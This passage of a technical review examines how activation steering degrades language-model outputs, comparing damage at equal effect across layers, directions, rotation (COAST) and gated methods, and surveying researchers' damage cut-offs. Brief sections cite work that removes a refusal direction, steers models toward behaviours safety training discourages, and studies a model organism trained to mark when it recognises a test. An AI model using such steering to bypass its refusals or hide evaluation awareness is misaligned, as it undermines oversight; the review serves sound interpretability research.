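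The damage also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. When Auto Steer made Llama-3.1-8B concise, diplomatic or persuasive, accuracy stayed near 61%. With 171 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so there may have been no real loss. The humorous and emotional styles lowered accuracy to about 33%, and an educational style lowered it to 24.7%, with coherence between 1.4 and 1.8. The damaging requests were often the ones that asked for the greatest change, since academic questions already call for concise and formal answers.

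Steering reduced accuracy less on average in Llama-3.3-70B than in the smaller model, but it could still cause severe losses. A motivational style lowered the larger model's accuracy to 36.3%, about 49 points below its unsteered average, while the educational style lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 39 points. Sprejer and colleagues describe the larger model's losses as less extreme, which is true on average but not for the motivational style.

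Less coherent replies tended to be wrong more often. Replies with a coherence rating near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those rated 5. But the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.30, so a coherence rating can't replace a test of accuracy.

### Small losses, and a closer look at the figures

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* describes general performance as "virtually unchanged" by steering. Its capability tests used contrastive activation addition with vectors for self-awareness, a preference for immediate rewards, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The tests applied each vector at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, which gives six settings per model. The table shows MMLU accuracy.

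| Model | Unsteered | Lowest of six settings | Highest of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 42.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 59.6% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

The description fits Qwen2.5-3B and, more loosely, the 14B and 32B models. It doesn't fit Llama, which lost 3.6 to 8.5 points in every setting, with an average loss of 6.0. Llama's TriviaQA accuracy also fell in all six settings, by up to 3.7 points. Such a consistent fall is unlikely to be chance, and it weakens the paper's argument that steering makes jailbreaks easier without a general loss of ability, at least for Llama.

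The largest change was a 12.3-point improvement in Qwen2.5-7B's score. This model's unsteered score is suspiciously low, about 20 points below that of the 3B model from the same family. The scoring program may have failed to recognise many of the model's correct answers until steering changed their format. If so, the rise would be weak evidence of any change in the model's knowledge.

Gemma's result can't show whether steering caused damage, because its accuracy was 22.0% in every setting, with or without steering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The TriviaQA scores of the four Qwen models are also doubtful evidence. They were identical to one decimal place in all 24 steered runs, although the same vectors changed MMLU accuracy. The test may have been insensitive to steering, or the vectors may not have been active while it ran. Small losses are therefore well supported for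 only some of the six models.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of steering and the damage it caused depended largely on which kind of model was steered. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and of Qwen3 at three sizes (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters).

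Macocco and colleagues tried to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrot, dog or golf, into replies to general prompts like "Describe a place". They tested three methods: contrastive activation addition, a method that takes its direction from a classifier, and a method that transforms activations with a linear map. For each combination of model, method and concept, they sampled 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the prompt.

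In base models, steering could introduce the concept, but fluency and relevance fell steeply, partly because the text became repetitive. Contrastive activation addition had the best balance of the three methods. In instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the concept scores, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concepts with less damage than steering.

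The fluency scores are reasonably trustworthy. The researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them, and gave the same score as the judge on about 85%. But the result for instruction-tuned models doesn't show that they are robust to steering, since a vector that has almost no effect can do little damage.

Other experiments show that instruction-tuned models do respond to steering and that it can damage them. Stickland and colleagues saw both safer behaviour and worse answers in a chat model, and Braun and colleagues changed the sentiment of summaries from a safety-tuned Llama model. Macocco and colleagues' vectors may have been too weak for the instruction-tuned versions, or the models may have followed the prompt instead. Stronger vectors might have introduced the concepts but also damaged the text. Someone who finds a suitable strength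 for a base model therefore needs to test it again on the instruction-tuned version.

Macocco and colleagues and Braun and colleagues both found that larger models produced better text under steering, and the average losses from Auto Steer were also smaller in the larger model, but the reasons are unclear. Macocco and colleagues found that steering had less effect in larger models, so the smaller loss in their experiments may simply reflect that weaker effect. Braun and colleagues found that steering had more effect in larger models. They suggest that the extra layers help absorb the disturbance, but they did not test this directly. The strength settings could also be relatively weaker in models with longer activations.

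### Why the results disagree

Differences in steering strength probably explain much of the disagreement, but the published strengths aren't relative to typical activation lengths, so they can't be compared directly. In the summarisation experiments, a strength of 1.5 means one and a half times the difference between two sets of mean activations. The 1.5 in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* multiplies vectors from other data and other models, so it may change the activations much less or much more. Soo and colleagues use absolute lengths, and Auto Steer sets its own values.

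The measured damage also depends on the task. Sprejer and colleagues made their models reason in writing, so steering could disrupt any of the many tokens before the answer. Some of their 14 requests were also for styles that clash with exam questions. Even at the same steering strength, this test would probably show larger losses than a standard multiple-choice test.

Some studies also use measures that rank the same texts differently. Macocco and colleagues used another model, OLMo2-13B, to calculate the perplexity of the generated text, and found zero correlation with the judge's fluency scores. A loop of the words "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, about 2.5 nats per token better than the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?", which had a perplexity of 50.31. By contrast, the number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation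 of 0.81 with fluency.

The zero correlation comes from 48 averages that combine different models and methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models often wrote fluent but unusual sentences with high perplexity, while steered models produced loops of repeated text with low perplexity. Mixing the two kinds of text can hide a relationship that exists within one method. The result is a good reason not to rank methods by the perplexity of their output, but it isn't evidence against the forward score, because a steered model stuck in a loop would predict the unsteered model's text badly.

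Finally, the studies rarely compare methods with equally large effects. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, and steering changed base models more than instruction-tuned ones. In both comparisons, the condition with the larger effect also did more damage. Part of the difference in damage may therefore come from the larger change in behaviour rather than from the quality of the method.

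### How far this evidence applies to a single token

Of these experiments, the one by Macocco and colleagues, which tested 60 concepts, is the closest to single-token steering. Each concept is one word, and the sentences used to build its vector refer to the concept by that word. Subtracting the average activation for sentences about other concepts from the average for "carrot" sentences should therefore give a vector that promotes the word as well as the topic. The failures look like what you would expect from promoting a token. For example, when steered towards carrots with the linear-map method, SmolLM3-3B repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

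The sentences used to make these vectors also mention vegetables, recipes and health, so the vectors are likely to promote related words too, and some of the damage may come from that. The judge scored the presence of the concept rather than the probability of the token, so we can't tell from the results how much fluency a model loses for a given rise in the target's logit.

The same limitation applies to the target "London" in Soo and colleagues' experiments. They multiplied a score for the intended behaviour by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. On Gemma-2-2B, contrastive activation addition scored 0.03 for London, while the two methods that aim at chosen feature effects scored 0.52 and 0.56. The low score could mean that the text was incoherent, that it didn't mention London, or both. Still, the scores show that two vectors for nearly the same word can perform very differently.

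The size of the losses can't be transferred to single-token vectors, which could do more or less damage. A style can appear through hundreds of different words, each needing only a small increase in probability. A rare token needs a much larger increase, which may require stronger and more damaging steering. However, the swap tests with the Jacobian lens showed that a difference of means contains much content that does little to promote any particular word. A vector built directly from the token could leave out that content and do less damage for the same effect.

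The exam results are the least likely to apply to vectors that promote a token. A request for humour or emotion changes how a model writes nearly every sentence of its reasoning, but a weak push towards "cocoa" might not change most of its work on a geometry problem. The curves for strength are more relevant, because any vector will eventually overwhelm the prompt's effect if it becomes much longer than the activations. Only a direct measurement can show whether a particular token becomes common before or after the text starts to break down.

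## At equal effect, what makes the damage larger or smaller?

Comparing the damage from different vectors, layers or methods fairly requires adjusting the steering strengths until the effects match, because the same strength α can have a large effect in one case and almost none in another. Experiments that allow this comparison suggest that the choice of layer and direction can change the damage by a large factor.

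### Why equal strength isn't a fair comparison

For a weak push, the rise in the target token's logit is proportional to α, while the KL divergence grows with α². Suppose that at α = 1, vector A raises the target's logit by 2 with a KL divergence of 0.10 nats per token, and vector B raises it by 4 with a divergence of 0.20. At half strength, B raises the logit by 2 with a divergence of only 0.05 nats, so it does half as much damage as A for the same effect. Comparing the vectors at α = 1 hides this because B's divergence there is twice A's. Dividing effect by damage at α = 1 also hides it, since the result is 20 for both.

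The ratio of effect to damage is misleading because it depends on the strength. Halving any vector's strength halves its effect and quarters its damage, so the ratio doubles. Squaring the effect before dividing by the damage removes this dependence and gives 40 for A and 80 for B at any low strength.

At higher strengths this correction fails, and a vector that does less damage than another at a small effect may do more at a large one. It is safer to run each method at several strengths, plot damage against effect, and compare the damage where the effects are equal. For a single target token, the effect could be measured as the token's average probability on prompts where the user wants it. If two methods raise the target's probability equally at every position, the intended part of the forward score is the same for both, so any difference between their scores comes from distortion.

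### The layer

Billa measures steering efficiency, the rise in the target token's probability divided by the KL divergence on the 50 unrelated prompts. For Gemma-2-2B, efficiency on prompts that continue a sequence, such as the months of the year, was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13, the middle layer. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at layer 23 and 0.094 at layer 13.

These figures were not measured at equal effect. In the sequence test, steering layer 13 produced no increase in the target's probability to three decimal places, so the efficiency would be zero however small the damage. In the arithmetic test, the probability rose by 0.239 at layer 23 and 0.006 at layer 13. Dividing these increases by the efficiencies gives divergences of about 0.29 and 0.06 nats. Steering layer 23 therefore did more damage, but it also raised the probability about 40 times as much.

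The later layer's advantage is even larger when the effects are matched. If the weak-push rule holds, reducing the effect at layer 23 to 0.006 would cut the damage there to about 0.0002 nats, several hundred times less than at layer 13. The exact factor is unreliable because 0.006 is rounded and the extrapolation is long, but layer 23 clearly does less damage at equal effect.

The same problem affects comparisons between concepts. The table shows some of Billa's results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column is efficiency times effect, which equals the squared effect divided by the damage.

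| Concept | Rise in target's probability | KL on unrelated prompts | Efficiency | Efficiency × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Geography | 0.240 | 0.027 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Even or odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.118 | 0.060 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The vector for even and odd numbers has slightly better efficiency than the one for Europe and Asia, although it barely changes the answer. It scores well because it is short (13.9, compared with 112.5). After the correction, it is about 30 times worse than the Europe and Asia vector. Across 27 concepts, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length, so much of the variation in damage came from the length of each difference-of-means vector.

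Billa predicts the best layer using the logit lens, which reads out a prediction before the last layer. At each layer, Billa measures the share of prompts for which the correct next token already ranks first in the whole vocabulary. On Gemma-2-2B, this share was zero up to layer 15 for all five main families of prompts and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Choosing the layer with the highest share, excluding the final layer, gave at least 99% of the largest possible effect in every family. The method needs no training and takes far less computation than testing every layer.

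The measure works because it tests whether the model's output stage can already decode the answer. In Billa's tests, a trained classifier separated target prompts from the rest with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering early layers had no effect. Those layers contained the information, but the difference of means did not point in a direction that raised the target's logit.

Another kind of vector can still steer well at the middle layer. Murphy and Brostow's Jacobian-lens vectors, which account for how later layers transform the added vector, worked at about half depth in 18 of 19 models. The failure at layer 13 is therefore evidence only against using a difference of means there.

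A push of the same length may also do less damage at later layers. Billa applied small random pushes to arithmetic prompts and measured the change in the logits per unit of length. This ratio fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at the final layer. Since damage from a weak push grows with the square of the logit changes, the same length of push would do roughly one-sixth as much damage at layer 24 as at layer 18.

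Logit-lens accuracy is less useful for identifying which concepts are easy to steer. Its rank correlation with the largest effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, but many concepts scored near zero on both. Among concepts with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, the two weakest models in this test, but stayed at 0.84 or above on the other three.

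The measure also requires prompts with one correct next token. It suits a vector for "cocoa" if there are enough prompts whose correct next token is "cocoa", but a style has no single correct token. For longer answers, Billa suggests testing the first token or adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the concept, and leaves a systematic test to future work.

### The direction

Two vectors of equal length, added at the same layers, can also do very different amounts of damage. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports both the effect and the damage of each direction, so the directions can be compared at equal effect. The experiment steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with normalised vectors at every token in layers 19 to 32.

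The table covers prompts that told the model to make up facts. The vectors came from the difference between deceptive and honest runs, measured either at the last token of the prompt or over the response. A judge model rated fabrication and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Direction | Strength | Fabrication | Coherence | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 91.0 | 90 | 4.81 |
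| From the last prompt token | −0.5 | 66.5 | 90 | 5.23 |
| | −1 | 6.9 | 94 | 7.28 |
| | −1.5 | 6.1 | 93 | 13.85 |
| From the response | −0.5 | 75.7 | 90 | 7.99 |
| | −1 | 19.1 | 90 | 48.17 |
| | −1.5 | 18.6 | 85 | 276 |

At a strength of −1, the response vector reduced fabrication to 19.1 and raised the loss on WikiText-2 by 2.30 nats per token. The prompt vector reached the same level of fabrication at a strength between −0.5 and −1, where it raised the loss by at most 0.41 nats per token, less than a fifth as much.

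Six random vectors of the same length gave perplexities of 5.67 to 5.85 at a strength of −1.5, an increase of less than 0.2 nats, so length alone can't explain the damage. But a direction that hardly changes the output will usually do little harm, and the random vectors left fabrication between 76.8 and 92.5. They therefore don't show how much damage is avoidable when steering has a strong effect.

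Another result shows how comparing vectors at equal strength can reverse the conclusion. Two other vectors were meant to increase fabrication in scenarios that tempted the model to lie without telling it to. At a strength of 1.5, the response vector raised the fabrication score to 47.8, and the prompt vector raised it to only 29.0. But the prompt vector had already passed its peak. At a strength of 1, it had reached 45.9 with a perplexity of 7.65, while the response vector had a perplexity of 35.5 when it scored 47.8.

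The perplexities were measured on Wikipedia text, and the model's answers were more coherent than one would expect from them. With the vector that gave a perplexity of 276, the answers still had a coherence rating of 85. However, the judge was lenient: among the answers it rated below 90 for coherence, its average rating was 50, compared with 24 from a human rater. All of these results come from one model.

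### Why some directions cost more than others

The cost of a direction depends on how strongly the later layers pass it on to the logits. Let δ be a small push and J the matrix of partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream at the steered layer. The push changes the logits by about Jδ. For a weak push, the KL divergence is half the variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities p:

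damage ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The matrix in brackets turns a set of logit changes into their variance, so F gives the damage per squared unit of length in each direction.

This quantity appears in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, by Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026). They chose a target token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and calculated the second derivatives of its NLL with respect to the steering vector. The result is α²F plus a term for the curvature of the later layers, and they argue that the first term usually dominates. They call the directions with the most curvature "sharp".

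F doesn't depend on the target token. To the extent that F dominates, the sharp directions are those in which a push of a given length changes the model's predictions most, whichever token the push is meant to promote.

A small part of a vector can cause most of its damage. Suppose one direction is 100 times as sharp as each of the others, and 3% of a vector's squared length lies along it. That part contributes 100 × 0.03 = 3 units of damage and the rest contributes 0.97, so the first causes 76% of the total.

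Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours at three layers each. They built the vectors by contrastive activation addition and found that the 15 sharpest directions usually accounted for 1 to 5% of a vector's squared length. For a random vector in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, the share would be about 0.4%. This may help explain why random vectors do so little damage for their length.

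Removing the sharp part from a vector for Llama cut the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions from about 19 nats to around 5 or 6. The vector lost less than 3% of its length, so the improvement didn't come from weaker steering. The test used a strength of 3, where even the reduced divergence was more than the 3.5 nats in the earlier example where a single token filled 97% of positions. The benefit for gentle steering needs a separate measurement.

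Removing the sharp part also improved the intended behaviour in all 25 tests on generated text. If a change improves the effect and reduces the divergence at the same strength, we don't need to match the effects to know it is better. But Azizi and colleagues plotted the divergence for only a few of these settings. Many of the original vectors were also poor, and a vector that already works well may gain less. For example, vectors meant to increase refusals in Qwen cut them from 78% to 36–44%, while the corrected vectors raised them to 88–98%.

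They also conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. In all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, steering along these directions made an opposing token more likely than the target on 53 to 100% of prompts. But random vectors did the same on 60 to 86% of prompts in most combinations, so results at the low end of the 53 to 100% range are no worse than those from random steering. The fall in divergence is stronger evidence that removing the sharp part helps.

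For a target-token vector, the sharp part may also contain some of the intended effect. The best weak push has to balance the two. If v_t is the Jacobian-lens vector for the target, the rise in its logit is proportional to v_t · v. The vector with the least damage for a given rise is then

v ∝ F⁻¹v_t

This formula shortens the push in sharp directions and keeps most of it in flat ones. Suppose the target's logit depends equally on two directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. The weak-push formula gives 12.6 nats of damage for raising the logit by 1 along v_t, and 0.5 nats for the same increase with the best vector. These numbers only illustrate the ratio, because 12.6 nats is far outside the range where the weak-push formula holds.

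Estimating F in thousands of dimensions from a few prompts would be noisy, and the formula would need a small constant added to F so that nearly flat directions don't dominate. Removing a few sharp directions is a cruder but more stable approximation. Removing too many can weaken the effect. For one behaviour in Llama, results were best with 5 directions removed and worse with 25.

### Rotating the activation and choosing where it lands

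Steering doesn't have to add a fixed vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, developed a method called COAST that chooses the new activation directly. They treat each feature in the model as a direction f, so that f · h measures how strongly the activation h expresses it. If steering replaces h with x, the feature changes by f · (x − h). The average squared change over all features other than the target is

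E[(f · (x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Movement is then penalized more in directions where those activations typically have large components.

COAST searches for the steered activation x that does the least damage. It fixes the cosine between x and the steering direction d at a chosen value, because without a constraint the least damaging choice would be to leave the original activation h unchanged. It also keeps the activation's length the same. For activations of length one, the allowed points lie on a sphere, like a line of latitude around d.

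If changes of the same size do equal damage in every direction, rotating h straight towards d does the least damage for a required cosine. Otherwise, a different endpoint can do less. Let h = (1, 0, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1), and require a cosine of 0.6. Suppose ordinary activations use the second and third directions together, so that Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 for that pair. Plain rotation ends at (0.8, 0, 0.6), with damage of 0.40. The point (0.72, −0.35, 0.6) has the same length and the same cosine with d, but its damage is only 0.23. Its negative second coordinate partly cancels the disturbance to features that combine the second and third directions.

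Damage inside the activations matters only if it predicts damage in the output. Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at a range of strengths with COAST and plain addition. The correlation between their damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Stronger steering both increases the measured damage and lowers accuracy, so this correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The distance the activation moved might correlate with accuracy almost as well. Comparing different methods at the same distance would show whether Σ adds information.

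They then steered four models towards a behaviour that safety training discourages and plotted accuracy against success rate, which does allow a comparison at equal effect. At the same success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percentage points more accurate than models steered with plain addition. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved accuracy but had little effect. Its success rate on Gemma-2-9B was below 10%, so it can't be compared with COAST at high success rates.

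Plain rotation towards the steering direction is a harder test, because COAST extends it. The table gives averages over the whole range of strengths.

| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
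| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The two methods are almost tied. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences of 0.3 points in accuracy could easily be chance. The scores are also averaged over steering strengths, so they don't compare the methods at equal effect and could hide a gain at one particular strength. Still, the scores suggest that most of COAST's advantage over plain addition comes from the rotation and not from Σ.

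Rotation and addition can turn an activation h to exactly the same direction, because both keep it in the plane that contains h and the steering direction d. Rotation preserves the activation's length, but adding a long vector increases it, so whatever the later layers add has less effect after the final normalisation. A fixed addition also turns short activations further than long ones, while rotation can bring every activation to the same angle. Either difference could explain why plain addition loses more accuracy.

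The curvature results may explain why Σ adds so little. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 in which activations vary most, and found no more overlap than between random sets of directions. COAST's Σ heavily penalizes directions with large activations, but the output may be more sensitive to other directions. Σ isn't identical to variance, though, because it also includes the mean activation. Running COAST with F in place of Σ would test this explanation directly.

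### Steering only where it is needed

A method can also reduce damage by applying less steering to text that doesn't need it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that changes from token to token. With ordinary vector addition, the update becomes

h ← h + g(h)·α·v

The gate g is a logistic regression at each steered layer. It is trained on a source set of texts that show the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, and a control set of neutral texts that steering should not affect. It outputs the estimated probability that an activation comes from the source set.

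Because damage grows with the square of a weak push, even an imperfect gate can greatly reduce the damage on neutral text. Suppose g is 0.9 on text that needs steering and 0.1 on neutral text. Raising α by a ninth restores the full effect on the text that needs it. The push on neutral text is then a ninth of its ungated size, so the damage there is about 1.2% of its ungated level.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the gate improved the Pareto front between toxicity and general performance for existing steering methods. A Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both effect and damage, so this compares the methods along the whole curve. They also report lower toxicity and better preserved performance than three earlier methods that steer selectively.

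If the damage test contains only neutral text, a gate can improve the result without making the vector any less harmful where the gate is open. The gate also has to open on the right text. It is trained on the average activation of each whole text, because nobody has labelled which tokens are toxic, but during generation it is applied to one token at a time. A poor trigger can do serious damage, as it did with Herbster and colleagues' selective method, where MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points.

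The paper's opening illustration, which is close to single-token steering, shows a vector that makes a model mention pears and a gate that applies the vector only when the text is about fruit. With a gate like this, the vector would not add "pear" to an essay on bridges, but it might still add it to a recipe for apple pie. A fair damage test for a gated vector therefore needs prompts on the related subject where the target word would be wrong.

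## What limits on damage have researchers set?

Comparing vectors at equal effect shows which one does less damage, but not how much damage is acceptable. Researchers have set cut-offs on perplexity, coherence ratings, benchmark accuracy and KL divergence, but they don't appear to share one. None of the cut-offs below limits the rise in NLL, in nats per token, on free generations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose capping the rise in cross-entropy but don't give a value.

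The cut-offs also serve different purposes. Researchers use some to discard single broken outputs, some to help choose a steering strength, and some to support a claim that steering has not harmed the model. A cut-off that removes only gibberish is too loose to support that claim.

### Discarding broken outputs

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered a model along sparse-autoencoder features and recorded, for each feature, the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 points. Before counting refusals, they dropped any completion that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had a perplexity above e^5 (about 148) under the unsteered model.

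A perplexity limit of e^5 is very lenient, because it allows an average NLL of 5 nats per token. If ordinary tokens average 2 nats and each misplaced "cocoa" has an NLL of 11.5, as in the earlier example, nearly a third of the text would have to be misplaced "cocoa" before the average reached 5. Loops can also pass, because the repetition check detects only the same token many times in a row. The loop of "carrots are carrot" that Macocco and colleagues found had a perplexity of 4.29 under another model, so it would probably pass all three checks.

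Khan and colleagues do not explain why they set the perplexity limit at 5. They do justify the 10-point threshold on refusals by noting that rewording the prompts in pilot runs changed the refusal rate by only 3 to 4 points. They could have used the same reasoning to set the perplexity limit.

Dropping outputs can also change the measured effect. At layer 20, the filter removed about 24% of completions. Suppose a model refuses 25 of 100 prompts without steering, and that steering breaks 24 completions and leaves 30 refusals among the other 76. Excluding the broken completions gives a refusal rate of 39.5%, a rise of 14.5 points, which passes the threshold. Counting them as non-refusals gives a rate of 30%, a rise of only 5 points.

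In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) count an answer as misaligned only if it meets a benchmark's criterion for harm and a judge model rates its coherence above 50 out of 100, a rule they take from Betley and colleagues. They divide this count by the number of prompts, so incoherent answers stay in the total. This avoids inflating the misalignment rate, but a model can look safer because its answers have become incoherent, and the rate did fall at high steering strengths as outputs degenerated. Whether or not incoherent answers stay in the total, the share of outputs that fail the coherence check is a measure of damage and should be reported.

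### Choosing a strength

A limit on a whole steering setting applies to an average over many outputs, not to each output. For example, Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the baseline's coherence rating, and chose the one that produced the strongest honesty or compassion.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, set their limit on benchmark accuracy instead. They had trained Qwen3.5-27B to write the section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, and they used steering to make the sign more or less frequent. For each direction, they tried eleven groups of six layers at strengths of 4%, 8% and 12% of the residual stream's median length at each layer. Among the settings that kept accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions, within 5 points of the unsteered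 model's, they chose the one that changed the sign's frequency most.

This first search used 200 questions, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. Even if the baseline were known exactly, a setting that truly lowered accuracy by 8 points would have about a one-in-six chance of passing. Searching 33 settings makes it more likely that chance affected the choice.

Donnelly and colleagues then compared nearby strengths on 500 questions. To make the sign less frequent, they chose a strength of 12%, which cut its frequency from 98.1% to 46.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. They did not choose 13%, which had a larger effect, even though its accuracy loss of 4.0 points was within their 5-point limit. To make the sign more frequent, they accepted a loss of 3.6 points.

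*LocUS* (2026) allows a steering strength only if perplexity on Wikipedia text is at most twice the unsteered value and MMLU accuracy is at least 0.99 times the unsteered value. The accuracy limit is much stricter, since a model that scores 60% on MMLU may lose only 0.6 percentage points. Even with all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so chance could decide whether a strength passes.

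Other studies limit the share of bad texts. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) keeps a range of strengths only if at most 5% of the texts loop at each end of the range. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) treats a strength as coherent if a grader model passes at least 8 of 10 texts. A strength at which the grader would pass 70% of all texts has a 38% chance of meeting this rule. The study searches for a strength by halving the range from 0 to 100 ten times, which narrows it to about 0.1, but ten texts are too few to support such a fine distinction. The study averages three of these searches, which reduces the noise.

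A comparison between methods may not need a cut-off. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) chooses the strength of one intervention so that its average KL divergence is as close as possible to another's. The chosen strength, 1.25, stayed the same when the calibration was repeated with each of 17 blocks of data left out in turn. Matching the divergences makes the comparison fairer, but both interventions could still do too much damage.

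### Claiming that a model is unharmed

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues set the best-known cut-off on KL divergence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each of 13 chat models, they looked for a direction whose removal from the residual stream would stop the model refusing harmful requests. They rejected any candidate whose removal changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats or more. They measured the divergence at the last token of each of 32 prompts, where the model predicts the first token of its reply.

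The filter was meant to exclude directions that change behaviour on harmless prompts, not to show that the chosen direction was harmless. An average of 0.1 over 32 prompts allows a divergence of about 3 nats on one prompt if the others don't change. A direction that causes a small change on every prompt can also pass. For example, if the usual first word has a probability of 0.90, the divergence reaches 0.1 only when that probability falls to about 0.72.

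The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected had divergences between 0.014 and 0.092, so all of them met the limit. Yet removing the direction from Qwen 7B lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The divergence is measured on the first word of replies to everyday requests, so it is a poor test of whether a model can still do a long calculation.

The filter also covers only removing a direction, which has no adjustable strength. Adding the same direction with a large α could do far more damage. Siu and colleagues still adopted the value 0.1 for choosing steering directions, and *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied it unchanged to compressed models.

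Dang and Ngo flag perplexity above 2.0 as a sign of unstable or collapsed text. Their method never exceeded this limit, which they present as evidence of stability. But text that is fluent but wrong, or that repeats itself, can also have a perplexity below 2.0, so the result supports only the claim that the text was predictable.

Researchers who claim that damage is below a limit should show that the whole confidence interval lies below it, not just the measured value. Donnelly and colleagues describe their chosen settings as the most effective "without losing performance", but performance fell by 3.6 points at one of those settings. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 9. Comparing the runs question by question would narrow the interval. The result was good enough for choosing a strength, but it doesn't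 show that performance was unharmed.

### The cut-offs side by side

| Study | Quantity | Limit | What happens beyond it | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Perplexity of one steered text under the unsteered model | e^5, about 148 | The text is dropped | Removes incoherent text; no reason for the value |
| Cao and colleagues | Coherence rating of one answer | Above 50 out of 100 | The answer doesn't count as misaligned | Follows Betley and colleagues |
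| Herbster and colleagues | Average coherence rating | At least 90% of baseline | The setting is excluded | Preserves coherence while maximising the trait |
| Donnelly and colleagues | StrategyQA accuracy | Within 5 points of unsteered | The setting is excluded | Preserves performance |
| *LocUS* | Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy | At most 2 times and at least 0.99 times unsteered | The strength is excluded | Restricts the choice of strength |
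| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Share of texts that loop | 5% | The range of strengths is excluded | Restricts repetition |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Texts that pass a coherence grader | At least 8 of 10 | The strength counts as incoherent | Keeps steered text coherent |
| Arditi and colleagues | KL divergence at the last token of harmless prompts | Below 0.1 nats | The direction is excluded | Avoids changing behaviour on harmless prompts |
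| Dang and Ngo | Perplexity of generated text | 2.0 | The setting is flagged as unstable | Signals possible collapse; the value is a default |

The last column mostly explains why a limit is useful, not why it has that particular value.

### Converting between nats and perplexity

If the average NLL rises by d nats per token, perplexity rises by a factor of e^d. The total NLL of a text rises by d times the number of tokens.

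| Rise per token | Perplexity is multiplied by | Total over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.010 | 2 nats |
| 0.10 nats | 1.105 | 20 nats |
| 0.69 nats | 2.0 | 139 nats |
| 1.00 nats | 2.72 | 200 nats |

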